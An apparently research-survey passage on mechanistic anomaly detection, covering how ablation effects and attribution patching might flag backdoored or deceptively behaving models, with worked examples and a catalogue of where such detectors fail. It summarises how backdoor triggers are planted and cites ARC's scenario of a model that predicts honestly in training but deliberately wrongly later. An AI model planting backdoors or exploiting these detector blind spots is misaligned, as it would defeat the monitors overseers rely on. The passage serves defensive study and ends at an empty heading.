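# Attribution and gradient scores for detecting unusual mechanisms in neural networks

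## Background: the same output for different internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that a neural network produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the task with an image classifier that returns the same label, "airplane", for two kinds of picture. Some pictures show an airplane, and the label depends on features such as its wings. Others carry a small checkerboard pattern, and the label depends on the checkerboard because an attacker planted that rule during training.

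Someone with the correct labels can catch many of the checkerboard pictures, since most of them do not show airplanes. This check is impossible without labels, and it misses cases where the abnormal process happens to give the right answer, as it might for a photograph of a real airplane with the checkerboard in one corner.

Keenan and colleagues consider a defender who receives a trained model and knows nothing about how it was trained. The defender also has a trusted set of examples on which the model is assumed to work normally. Such a set is harder to collect than a set of correctly labelled examples, because the defender must be able to trust the model's processing as well as its answers. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the model produced its output by a process it also uses on the trusted set. In practice, a detector gives each input an anomaly score and raises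 an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Paul Christiano set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post about joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally when people cannot check the report. In the post's example, a model predicts what cameras will see in a vault that holds a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposed finding the normal reason for such predictions on examples without tampering, then testing whether each new prediction has the same reason.

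Detecting unusual mechanisms differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. In ARC's formulation, $f$ is a function that combines the model with some property of its output, and it varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on a set of normal inputs. Given a new input $x^*$, the detector has to estimate how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the normal inputs. An odd photograph of an airplane can count as normal because the model handles it with its usual wing-detecting process. An everyday street scene with a faint checkerboard counts as anomalous because it doesn't go through that process.

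A detector can also flag harmless mechanisms. If every trusted example in the vault story is a quiet night without a burglar, then a clever defence that stops a burglar is a new reason for the diamond to stay on camera. ARC acknowledged that a detector could flag that defence just as it would flag tampering.

The planted checkerboard is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker inserts the trigger into some examples in a clean training set and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then classifies clean inputs correctly but assigns inputs with the trigger to the target class. In text, the trigger can be a rare string such as "cf" or "mb".

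Backdoors dominate the experiments in this field because researchers have no reliable supply of models that behave deceptively of their own accord, and because with a backdoor the experimenter knows exactly which inputs are anomalous. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test for the same reasons. It also noted that recognising a triggered input should be far easier than finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. However, backdoors are artificial. One of the more natural cases in ARC's post is a story character who answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. Quirky models, which are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others, are an attempt to get closer to such cases.

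### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses parameters (also called weights) to compute a list of numbers, called its activations, from the list before it. The parameters are fixed after training, while the activations change from input to input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens, and each head weights those tokens in its own way. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the numbers at each token separately and adds the result to the stream. Because each head and each MLP layer makes its own addition, an experimenter can change one addition and let the rest of the network run as usual.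 A component is a part whose output can be changed separately in this way.

The network's final output is one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A higher logit means a higher probability for that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits shows which answer the model favors and how strongly. The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label, and it is low when the model gives that label a high probability.

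A gradient measures how fast one quantity, such as a logit or the loss, changes when each number in a list changes slightly. The list can be the numbers that represent the input, a component's activations, or the parameters. These gradients are quite different, so detectors built on them may behave differently. A gradient's size, or norm, measures total sensitivity and discards the direction.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

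Many detectors turn each input into a vector and compare it with the vectors of the trusted set. An activation-based score uses a vector of activations. An effect-based score uses a vector of estimates of how much each component affects the output, because effects are expected to follow the mechanism more closely than activations do. Both can use the same scoring rule, so an experimenter can keep the rule fixed and vary only what goes into it.

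The most common rule is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted mean measured in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction. For a vector $z$ it is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose that two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10 on the trusted set. A shift of 5 in the first one gives a distance of 5, and the same shift in the second gives only 0.5. The covariances matter too. If two activations always rise together on trusted inputs, a new input on which one rises and the other falls gets a large distance, even though neither value is remarkable alone.

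The formula inverts the covariance matrix, which may be impossible with thousands of activations and a modest trusted set. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also tried a variant that measures distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

The other rule, the local outlier factor (Breunig et al., 2000), does not use an overall mean. It uses the distances from the new point to its nearest neighbours to estimate how sparse the trusted data are around it, then compares this with the sparsity around those neighbours. A value near 1 means the two are similar, while a value well above 1 means the data are much sparser around the new point than around its neighbours.

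Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor can disagree sharply. Suppose the trusted vectors form two tight groups of equal size, one for "Yes" answers and one for "No". A point halfway between the groups lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the most normal value possible. Its local outlier factor is high because no trusted example is near it. However, using the local outlier factor requires the defender to store the whole trusted set and choose how many neighbours to count.

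Both rules work online, meaning they score each input using only trusted data. Offline detection can also use the whole unlabelled test batch. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to a high-stakes deployment, where the detector has to catch abnormal behaviour the first time it occurs. The offline setting is closer to gradual improvement, where people collect suspicious cases and use them to refine the detector. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the same group, suggests that offline detection may be easier if a model has only a few abnormal ways of working, because a batch will then contain many examples of each. This advantage may vanish if every anomaly is of a new kind.

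The main offline score in these experiments, quantum entropy, first whitens the test batch, rescaling it so that the trusted data would have equal spread in every direction. It then gives extra weight to directions in which the batch still varies too much. A setting moves the score between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the single direction of greatest excess variation. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) writes the second limit as a squared projection.

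Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs.

The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples but doesn't specify a threshold for raising an alarm. Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted examples would raise an alarm. If one input in a thousand is anomalous and the false-alarm rate stays at 5% in use, the detector produces about fifty false alarms for each real anomaly, even if it misses none. A useful monitor therefore needs more than a high AUROC.

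### Three senses of attribution

An attribution method scores how much each of several candidate causes contributed to one output of a model. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort these methods by whether the causes are input features (such as pixels or tokens), components inside the model, or training examples. They argue that the methods differ mainly in the kind of cause they score, since the same few techniques recur in all three groups.

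The simplest technique is to change something and measure how the output changes. For the airplane picture, a researcher can cover one patch of pixels at a time with grey and record how far the "airplane" logit falls. If the picture contains the planted trigger, the logit should fall most when the grey patch covers the checkerboard. The researcher can also replace the activation of one component with a reference value, such as its average, and measure the change in the output, which is the component's ablation effect. A component that detects wings should have a much larger ablation effect on ordinary airplane pictures than on the checkerboard pictures. To measure the influence of a training example directly, the researcher has to remove it and train the model again. Gradients give estimates in all three cases with less computation.

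Example-based attribution has to be adapted for anomaly detection because the defender does not have the training data. Keenan and colleagues instead attribute the output to the trusted set and measure how well any of its examples account for the model's behaviour on the new input. Trusted photographs of airplanes should account well for the label on another airplane, but poorly for a label caused by the checkerboard. Attribution to examples here therefore means attribution to trusted reference examples, whether or not the model trained on them.

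Researchers have built anomaly scores on each kind of attribution. An early example for pixels, *ML-LOO* (2019), used attribution to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. Near the model's decision boundary, an alteration too small to see drastically changed the attribution map. For text, Das and colleagues score each token by its gradient and the attention it receives, and use the highest token score as the score for the whole input.

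Johnston and colleagues estimated how ablations would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, then compared these estimates with those for trusted inputs. They used attribution patching, a gradient-based method that, to their knowledge, nobody had used for this kind of detection before. Keenan and colleagues compute their score by making many small changes to the model's parameters and checking whether the loss on the new input rises and falls together with the losses on trusted examples.

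The token score of Das and colleagues compares each token with the other tokens in the same input, so it needs clean data only to set the threshold, but it relies on the assumption that one or a few tokens cause the anomaly. This assumption fits a rare trigger word much better than a trigger spread over the meaning of a whole passage. Scores based on components or reference examples do not require the cause to be in any particular place in the input, but they depend more heavily on the trusted set, because a normal process missing from that set can look as unusual as a backdoor.

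## Why dependence was expected to reveal the mechanism

A component's activation shows what the component computed on an input, but not whether the output would have been different without that computation. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activation and run the rest of the network again.

### The exact ablation effect

Let $y(x)$ be the output quantity of interest on input $x$, for example the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The experimenter first runs the model normally and notes $y(x)$. They then run it again on the same input, overwrite the activation $a_c$ of component $c$ with a reference value $r$, and let every later layer recompute. The ablation effect is the difference between the two runs:

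$$E_c(x) = y(x;\ a_c \leftarrow r) - y(x).$$

An effect of −2 means that the quantity falls by 2 when the component loses its usual activation. The effects of all components on one input form the effect vector. Measuring them exactly takes one extra run per component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with two to four billion parameters and between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers, so a single input could need over a thousand runs. Detectors therefore estimate the effects with gradients, but the argument for using effects is about their exact values.

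The effect depends on the reference value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary and can push the network far outside its usual range, which makes the output noisy (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*). *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can also act as a strong signal to later components. Its alternative is the component's mean activation over a set of examples, on the grounds that the mean is the best general guess at a value one cannot observe.

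Mean ablation also has problems. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a state that the two neurons never reach. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a problem with taking a separate mean at each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablation removes nothing. The paper's method instead replaces the activation with a constant found by optimization.

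The experimenter can also take the reference value from another input, either a random one (resample ablation) or a matched one. In Mueller's example of a matched pair, "The manager" becomes "The managers", which changes the correct next word from "is" to "are". Matched pairs isolate one difference very well, but a defender who has never seen an anomaly cannot build a pair that includes one.

As Miller and colleagues explain, mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference examples and keep whatever is constant. This matters for anomaly detection.

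### The argument in five premises

Johnston and colleagues give the intuition behind effect-based scores, which is that where the normal rule and the faulty rule disagree, some change inside the model may switch the output from one rule's answer to the other's. Turning this intuition into an anomaly score requires five premises.

1. An anomaly lies in what the output depends on.
2. Activations also carry much variation that makes no difference to the output.
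3. Ablation effects summarise what the output depends on.
4. Different mechanisms give different patterns of effects.
5. The trusted data cover the normal patterns.

If all five hold, the network probably processed an input in an unusual way when the input's effect vector is unlike those of the trusted set. An effect-based score should also raise fewer false alarms than an activation-based score on inputs that are new in some harmless way.

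Advocates of mechanistic anomaly detection give the clearest support for the idea that an anomaly lies in what the output depends on. ARC's vault story includes a case designed to separate the reason for a prediction from everything else. A robber swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it down to the position of each atom. The camera image and the arrangement of atoms that produces it stay the same. The usual explanation still fails, because the atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, and here a very large disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement.

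In a discussion under Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch (2024), *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a reader proposed a more practical case, using automated search to find text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The person who replied agreed that the model would then be answering for a different reason, because the answer no longer varies with the question, but added that when 170 happens to be correct, it may be hard to tell to what extent the abnormal mechanism is present.

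Both posts support the goal, but neither proposes comparing vectors of ablation effects. Jenner and colleagues suggested methods inspired by causal abstraction, which describes a network by a simpler causal model, and by causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. They also wrote that anomalous mechanisms have no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The first premise is therefore partly a choice about what to count as an anomaly.

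### A gate that selects one of two answers

EleutherAI suggested that a quirky model might compute both the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer on every prompt, then choose at the end, giving the correct one for characters like "Alice" and the faulty rule's for characters like "Bob". EleutherAI made this suggestion while discussing sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. If the model works this way, the same features could be active for Alice and Bob, but intervening on them would have different effects.

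The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real model. Suppose that a model always computes the answers $A = 2$ and $B = -1$, and that a gate $g$ selects one of them:

$$\text{output} = gA + (1-g)B.$$

With zero as the reference value, the two settings of the gate look like this:

| | $g = 1$ | $g = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations $(A, B)$ | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Output | 2 | −1 |
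| Effects of ablating $(A, B)$ | (−2, 0) | (0, +1) |

The effects in the two columns differ, although a detector that compares only the activations of $A$ and $B$ cannot separate them. The output also differs in this example, but if both answers were 2, it would be 2 for either setting of the gate. The effects would still be (−2, 0) for one setting and (0, −2) for the other, so they would separate two processes that produce the same answer from the same values of $A$ and $B$.

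However, the gate is also an activation. If $g$ is 1 on every trusted input, its spread on those inputs is close to zero, and an input with $g = 0$ gets an enormous Mahalanobis distance. An activation-based score that includes the gate therefore flags the anomaly without any ablation. More generally, the activations at one layer, taken over all tokens, determine everything that happens in later layers. Together with the reference values used for ablation, they also determine the effect of ablating any later component. Ablation effects therefore cannot add information about later layers. They can only make the relevant differences larger compared with the irrelevant ones, so that a simple rule like the Mahalanobis distance can detect them.

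That can help when the gate's activation also varies on normal inputs. Suppose the model selects $A$ whenever $g$ is above zero and $B$ otherwise, and that trusted values of $g$ are spread evenly between 0 and 6. An input with $g = -0.1$ lies 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, barely further than the most extreme trusted inputs at 1.7, but its effects change from (−2, 0) to (0, +1). This advantage disappears if some trusted inputs also use $B$, because the trusted set then contains the pattern (0, +1) and the effect-based score would not flag the input either.

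Effects can also help when harmless changes in other activations outweigh the change in the gate. If the activations are uncorrelated, a gate that is 3 standard deviations from its mean adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. A change of topic that moves 100 activations irrelevant to the output by 1 standard deviation each adds 100, so a normal question on a new topic can score as far more anomalous than a question on a familiar topic that switches the gate. Ablating those irrelevant activations has no effect on the output, so the topic change does not appear in the effect vector. An activation-based score can also miss a gate that never varies on trusted data if the score measures distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which the trusted data vary most.

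Real activations show some evidence of harmless novelty. In a quirky model that answers questions about city populations, EleutherAI found that the activations at layer 1 formed strong clusters unrelated to whether the example was true or false, trusted or new, normal or anomalous. At layer 16, the top principal component separated normal from anomalous examples, but the second separated the easy trusted questions from harder normal ones. A detector that treats both directions alike would give normal questions higher anomaly scores because they are hard.

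Ablation would not necessarily fix this. EleutherAI suggested that the second component might track the logarithm of the population, which is how the dataset defines difficulty. A model that classifies cities by whether their population exceeds a threshold should depend on that quantity, so the effects of ablation are likely to shift along with the activations. In the gate example, ablating $A$ has an effect of $-A$ when the gate selects it, so if harder questions give $A$ an unusual value, the effect is unusual too. Using effects filters out novelty that doesn't affect the output, but much harmless novelty is in things that the output should depend on.

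EleutherAI also looked directly for a switch by replacing activations from each Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt and estimating the effect on each connection between components. In several datasets, a connection from MLP layer 30 to MLP layer 31 appeared to play a large part in switching between the two behaviours, which fits the idea of a choice made near the end of the network. However, the experiment used prompts already known to be anomalous. Ablating attention heads alone could not have found this connection, as EleutherAI noted, so an effect vector has to include the relevant components to be useful.

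### Dependence that ablation misses

The gate example works only because the reference value is zero. If the experimenter instead replaces each answer with its trusted mean, nothing changes, because $A$ is always 2 and $B$ is always −1. The effects of ablating the two answers are then (0, 0) whichever one the gate selects. Ablating the gate can still reveal the anomaly. If $g$ is always 1 on trusted inputs, replacing it with its mean has no effect on those inputs, but on an input with $g = 0$ the replacement moves the output from −1 to 2, an effect of +3. This is the kind of intervention that Johnston and colleagues had in mind. But the gate's activation is unusual on this input, so an activation-based score would already have flagged it.

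The same failure occurs whenever a component happens to be at its mean. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of activations, with weight $w_c$ on component $c$ and trusted mean $\mu_c$. The effect of mean ablation is then

$$E_c(x) = -w_c\,(a_c - \mu_c),$$

which is zero if $a_c = \mu_c$, however large the weight is. Mean ablation therefore measures how far an activation is from normal, multiplied by how much the output depends on it. An anomaly that changes only the dependence can go unnoticed.

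Random references from other inputs only partly solve the problem. A single random draw usually gives a nonzero effect, but the result depends on which input is drawn. Averaging the effects over many draws removes this noise but, for a weighted sum, gives the same formula as mean ablation. The experimenter could average the absolute effects instead, but this takes more runs and loses the sign.

Redundancy also hides dependence. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, $\max(A, B)$, and both are 2. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 2, so each signal's individual effect is zero, even though setting both to zero would reduce the output to 0. Mueller compares this to two children who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by a test that removes one rock at a time, neither rock broke it. *Representation in large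 language models* (2025) argues that an intervention that changes nothing does not show that a component has no role.

A detector that relies on effects can miss an anomaly when two different redundant mechanisms have the same effects. Suppose there is a third signal $C$ and the output is the largest of the three. On trusted inputs, $A$ and $B$ are both 2 and $C$ is zero. On an anomalous input, $B$ and $C$ are both 2 and $A$ is zero. All three effects are zero in both cases, although the activations clearly differ. If the trusted inputs relied on $A$ alone, their effects would be (−2, 0, 0), and the anomalous input's zeros would stand out.

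In one of ARC's proposed test cases, a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and the detector has to identify which proposition led to that answer. If the model represents both as true, removing either reason alone leaves the answer unchanged.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is common in trained networks. For example, engineers can remove many parameters with little loss in performance. But he notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated exactly simultaneous redundancy of this sort in a large language model. Several causes of the same output usually add up, so ablating each one still has a measurable effect. There is better evidence for backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when an experimenter ablates another head. The measured effect then understates what the ablated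 head normally contributes.

Ablating components in groups would reveal such cases, but the computation required grows quickly. A model with 1,188 components has 705,078 pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search over groups, and also the opposite intervention, injecting a high activation into an inactive component to see if that produces the behaviour.

Effects on the final output can also miss the earlier steps of a mechanism, because the output can depend on one step, and that step on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one. In the small language model Pythia 70M, previous researchers had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their map of the model's behaviour, built from effects on the final prediction, showed nothing feeding into this feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain of earlier features that detected individual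 numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. If an abnormal process altered only how the model builds such a feature, a vector of effects on the final logits might barely change.

### Different mechanisms in the same components

Even perfect measurements would not help distinguish two mechanisms with similar effects. ARC anticipated mechanisms that share components. In its example, a model trained to predict videos actually selects whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Accurate predictions serve that goal during training, but deliberately wrong ones serve it later. ARC hoped that a detector could still separate the two behaviours, because the predictions would vary with the model's beliefs about the world during training and with its strategy later. But a list with one number per component may not record that difference.

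Li and Subramani tested how task-specific components are, using five language models and six tasks that ranged from addition to science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit to zero and compared the damage to its own task with the damage to the others.

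The results depended on the size of the components. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second method of estimating importance gave a gap of 5.4 points. When the components were individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

If addition and science questions rely on largely the same components, two rules for answering the same question may well do the same. This counts against the premise that different mechanisms have different effects, without refuting it. Two inputs can have the same circuit and opposite effects, because a circuit shows only which components matter, while an effect vector also shows how much each one matters and in which direction. Most of the overlap was in MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components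 shared by all six tasks were MLP layers and three were attention heads. Effects for attention heads alone, the kind EleutherAI mainly used, may therefore distinguish mechanisms better than the overall overlap suggests, but they leave out the MLP layers where EleutherAI found the apparent switch.

Using neurons would make the effects more specific but less consistent across examples. The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an individual example's components when these were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. If the important neurons change from one normal example to the next, a new normal example will also have a pattern that the trusted set doesn't contain. Li and Subramani found that sparse-autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. This makes it seem less likely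 that a better choice of components would give effects that are both distinctive and stable.

### Whether the trusted data cover the normal patterns

A model may have many normal ways of reaching the same answer. ARC considered a simplified case in which there are $N$ separate reasons for the diamond to appear on camera, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on the training data. The defender doesn't know which reasons are bad but believes that bad ones account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. Any set of reasons $S$ could then be the complete set of good ones if

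$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ \geq\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

For a new input, the detector searches the sets $S$ that satisfy this condition for the one that explains the least of the model's prediction. If that set explains almost none of it, the detector flags the input as suspicious.

This rule is cautious and can flag normal inputs. ARC imagined a billion equally common reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion. Each reason is then rare enough to leave out of $S$, so an input that relies on any one of them looks as suspicious as tampering. ARC regarded such false alarms as manageable. A distance-based score can make a similar mistake when a normal mechanism is rare in the trusted set. It also has no parameter like $\varepsilon$ that lets the defender specify how rare a mechanism must be to count as suspicious.

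New but desirable mechanisms, such as the clever defence that keeps the diamond in the vault, are a greater difficulty. In the comments on ARC's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want the system to do things for unusual reasons. Effects offer no obvious way to distinguish good new mechanisms from bad ones, since both should change them.

ARC's tentative answer was to use two measurements, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both read normal on a quiet night and after a successful defence, because the diamond is safe. A robber who tampers with the equipment has to fake each reading separately. The detector could therefore accept a new mechanism as long as both readings still have the same normal cause. ARC thought the problem was probably not fixable with only one sensor. Ablation effects on the difference between a "Yes" and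 a "No" logit are close to the one-sensor case, because they describe what a single output quantity depends on.

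## Estimating component effects with gradients

Exact ablation needs a separate run for each component, so the compute for $n$ inputs and $k$ components grows in proportion to $nk$ (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). With 1,000 trusted examples and 1,188 components, that is almost 1.2 million forward passes (runs from input to output) before the detector scores anything. Smaller components require many more passes. Treating each neuron at each token as a separate component, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons to ablate for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

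### One gradient for all components

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing these runs with a linear approximation. Let $S(a)$ be the output quantity, written as a function of one component's activation $a$. The input stays fixed and later layers respond to any change in $a$. A Taylor expansion gives the value of $S$ after the experimenter replaces $a$ with a reference value $a'$:

$$S(a') = S(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} + \text{terms of second and higher order in } (a'-a).$$

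Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching estimate:

$$\text{effect} = S(a') - S(a) \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

Activations are usually vectors, so the dot is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If $a = (1, 4)$, the reference is $(0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, the estimated effect is $(-1)(0.5) + (-2)(-1) = 1.5$.

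The saving comes from the backward pass, the calculation that also supplies gradients during training. It works from the output back to the input, computing the gradient for every activation along the way. Estimating the effects of swapping activations between two prompts takes a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are. With mean ablation, a detector can compute the reference values once from the trusted set, so each new input takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

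Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so scoring an input takes roughly as much as three forward passes. In his example of GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each token separately takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching.

The estimate is exact if the output is a weighted sum of activations, because the gradient for each component is then its weight. Any error beyond that of exact mean ablation therefore comes from nonlinearity in the network. Like exact mean ablation, the estimate misses components whose activations happen to equal their mean.

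Linearity also makes the estimates easy to combine. The estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each token. Estimates from different layers do not add up this way, because changing an early activation also changes the later ones.

The choice of output quantity matters more for gradient estimates than for exact ablation. Syed, Rager and Conmy point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that the method fails for the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original one. This divergence is zero before any change and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Using the difference between two logits avoids the problem.

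### Effects along a single connection

A component can influence the output by many routes, and its ablation effect is the result of all of them together. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of one connection, from a component $A$ to a later component $B$. EleutherAI writes the estimate as

$$\Delta S = (o_A - o_A')^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_B},$$

where $o_A - o_A'$ is the change in $A$'s output and $i_B$ is the input to $B$. Reversing the subtraction only flips the sign. The formula covers influence that goes directly from $A$ to $B$ and then by any route to the output. It leaves out influence that bypasses $B$ or reaches it through some other component.

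Suppose changing $A$ raises $S$ by 2 through $B$ and lowers it by 2 through $C$. The component effect of $A$ is then zero, but the effects of its edges to $B$ and $C$ are +2 and −2. An abnormal process that reroutes $A$'s output could therefore change the edge effects without changing the component effect. EleutherAI used this formula to find the apparent switch between two MLP layers in quirky models.

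One backward pass is still enough for every connection. Syed and colleagues explain that the input to $B$ is the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, so a small change in $A$'s contribution changes the sum by the same amount. The gradient with respect to $A$'s contribution therefore equals the gradient with respect to $B$'s whole input, which the backward pass has already computed. In transformers, LayerNorm complicates this because it normalises the stream before each component reads it, so Nanda treats the scaling factor as fixed.

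Nanda expected the linear approximation to work better for connections than for components, since changing one connection disturbs the network less. But the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. The estimates still take little compute, but a detector would have to learn the normal range of hundreds of thousands of them from a modest trusted set.

### Where the linear estimate breaks down

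A gradient describes the slope at the starting point only. The function $\tanh(a)$ is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, while $\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Both have flat regions:

| Output quantity | Change in $a$ | Gradient at start | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(a)$ | 3 to 0 | 0.0099 | −0.03 | −0.995 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a-1)$ | 0.5 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
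| $\tanh(a)$ | 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.995 |

In the first row, the output depends heavily on $a$, but the curve is so flat at $a = 3$ that the estimate misses 97% of the effect. In the second row, the ReLU is off at the start, so the gradient is zero even though a larger $a$ would switch it on. In the last row, the curve is steep at the start and then flattens, so the estimate is three times too large.

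Attention behaves much like $\tanh$. If only one token's match score varies, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of the score. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is on a flat part of the curve, so the gradient greatly understates the effect of a large change in the score.

Some of these errors disappear with a better choice of activation to ablate. In the ReLU example, ablating the neuron's output instead of its input gives an estimate of exactly 2, because $S$ equals the output, which goes from 0 to 2. Kramár and colleagues chose the neuron's output for this reason, although the choice makes no difference to exact ablation. Johnston and colleagues likewise patched the outputs of attention heads, which avoids the flat regions inside the patched head but not those in the heads and MLP layers after it.

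### Measured accuracy

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The estimates matched exact patching well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream, where the replacement is a large change. LayerNorm also contributes to the error, because scaling the entire stream makes no difference after normalisation and so has a gradient of zero.

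Syed and colleagues found weaker agreement in 2023. They compared estimated and exact effects for individual connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The $R^2$ was 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit to one explained about a quarter of the variation in the other. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that the estimates were too large by about a factor of two. That conclusion seems too strong, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which by itself gives a slope of 0.52 when both sets of numbers have the same spread. However, they did find overestimates for several outlying connections, where the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the last row of the table.

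Despite this, in two of three tasks, ranking connections by their estimates recovered known circuits better than an established method based on exact patching. This success doesn't carry over directly to anomaly detection. Syed and colleagues averaged each connection's score over many prompts and only needed to know which connections ranked highest, whereas a detector has to use the actual scores from a single input.

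In 2024, Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the method missed in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two causes, one of which was saturated attention. Their remedy for it is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

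The other cause was cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimate is $10 - 9.975 = 0.025$, a twentieth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer and discards the sign of the effect, which a detector might need.

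Even without these corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other fast methods they tried. They recommend using it as a filter, then applying exact patching to the components with the largest estimates. This two-step approach works well for studying a few prompts but is less suited to a monitor that needs a full effect vector for every input.

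More recent results show that accuracy varies greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in models that control robots from images and written instructions. For one model, π0.5, the correlation between the two was 0.089, not statistically distinguishable from zero. For one type of input change, the exact effect was negative, but the estimate was positive and larger than for any other type. For the other models, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, whereas Nanda had expected the approximation to work best near the output.

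### More faithful estimates

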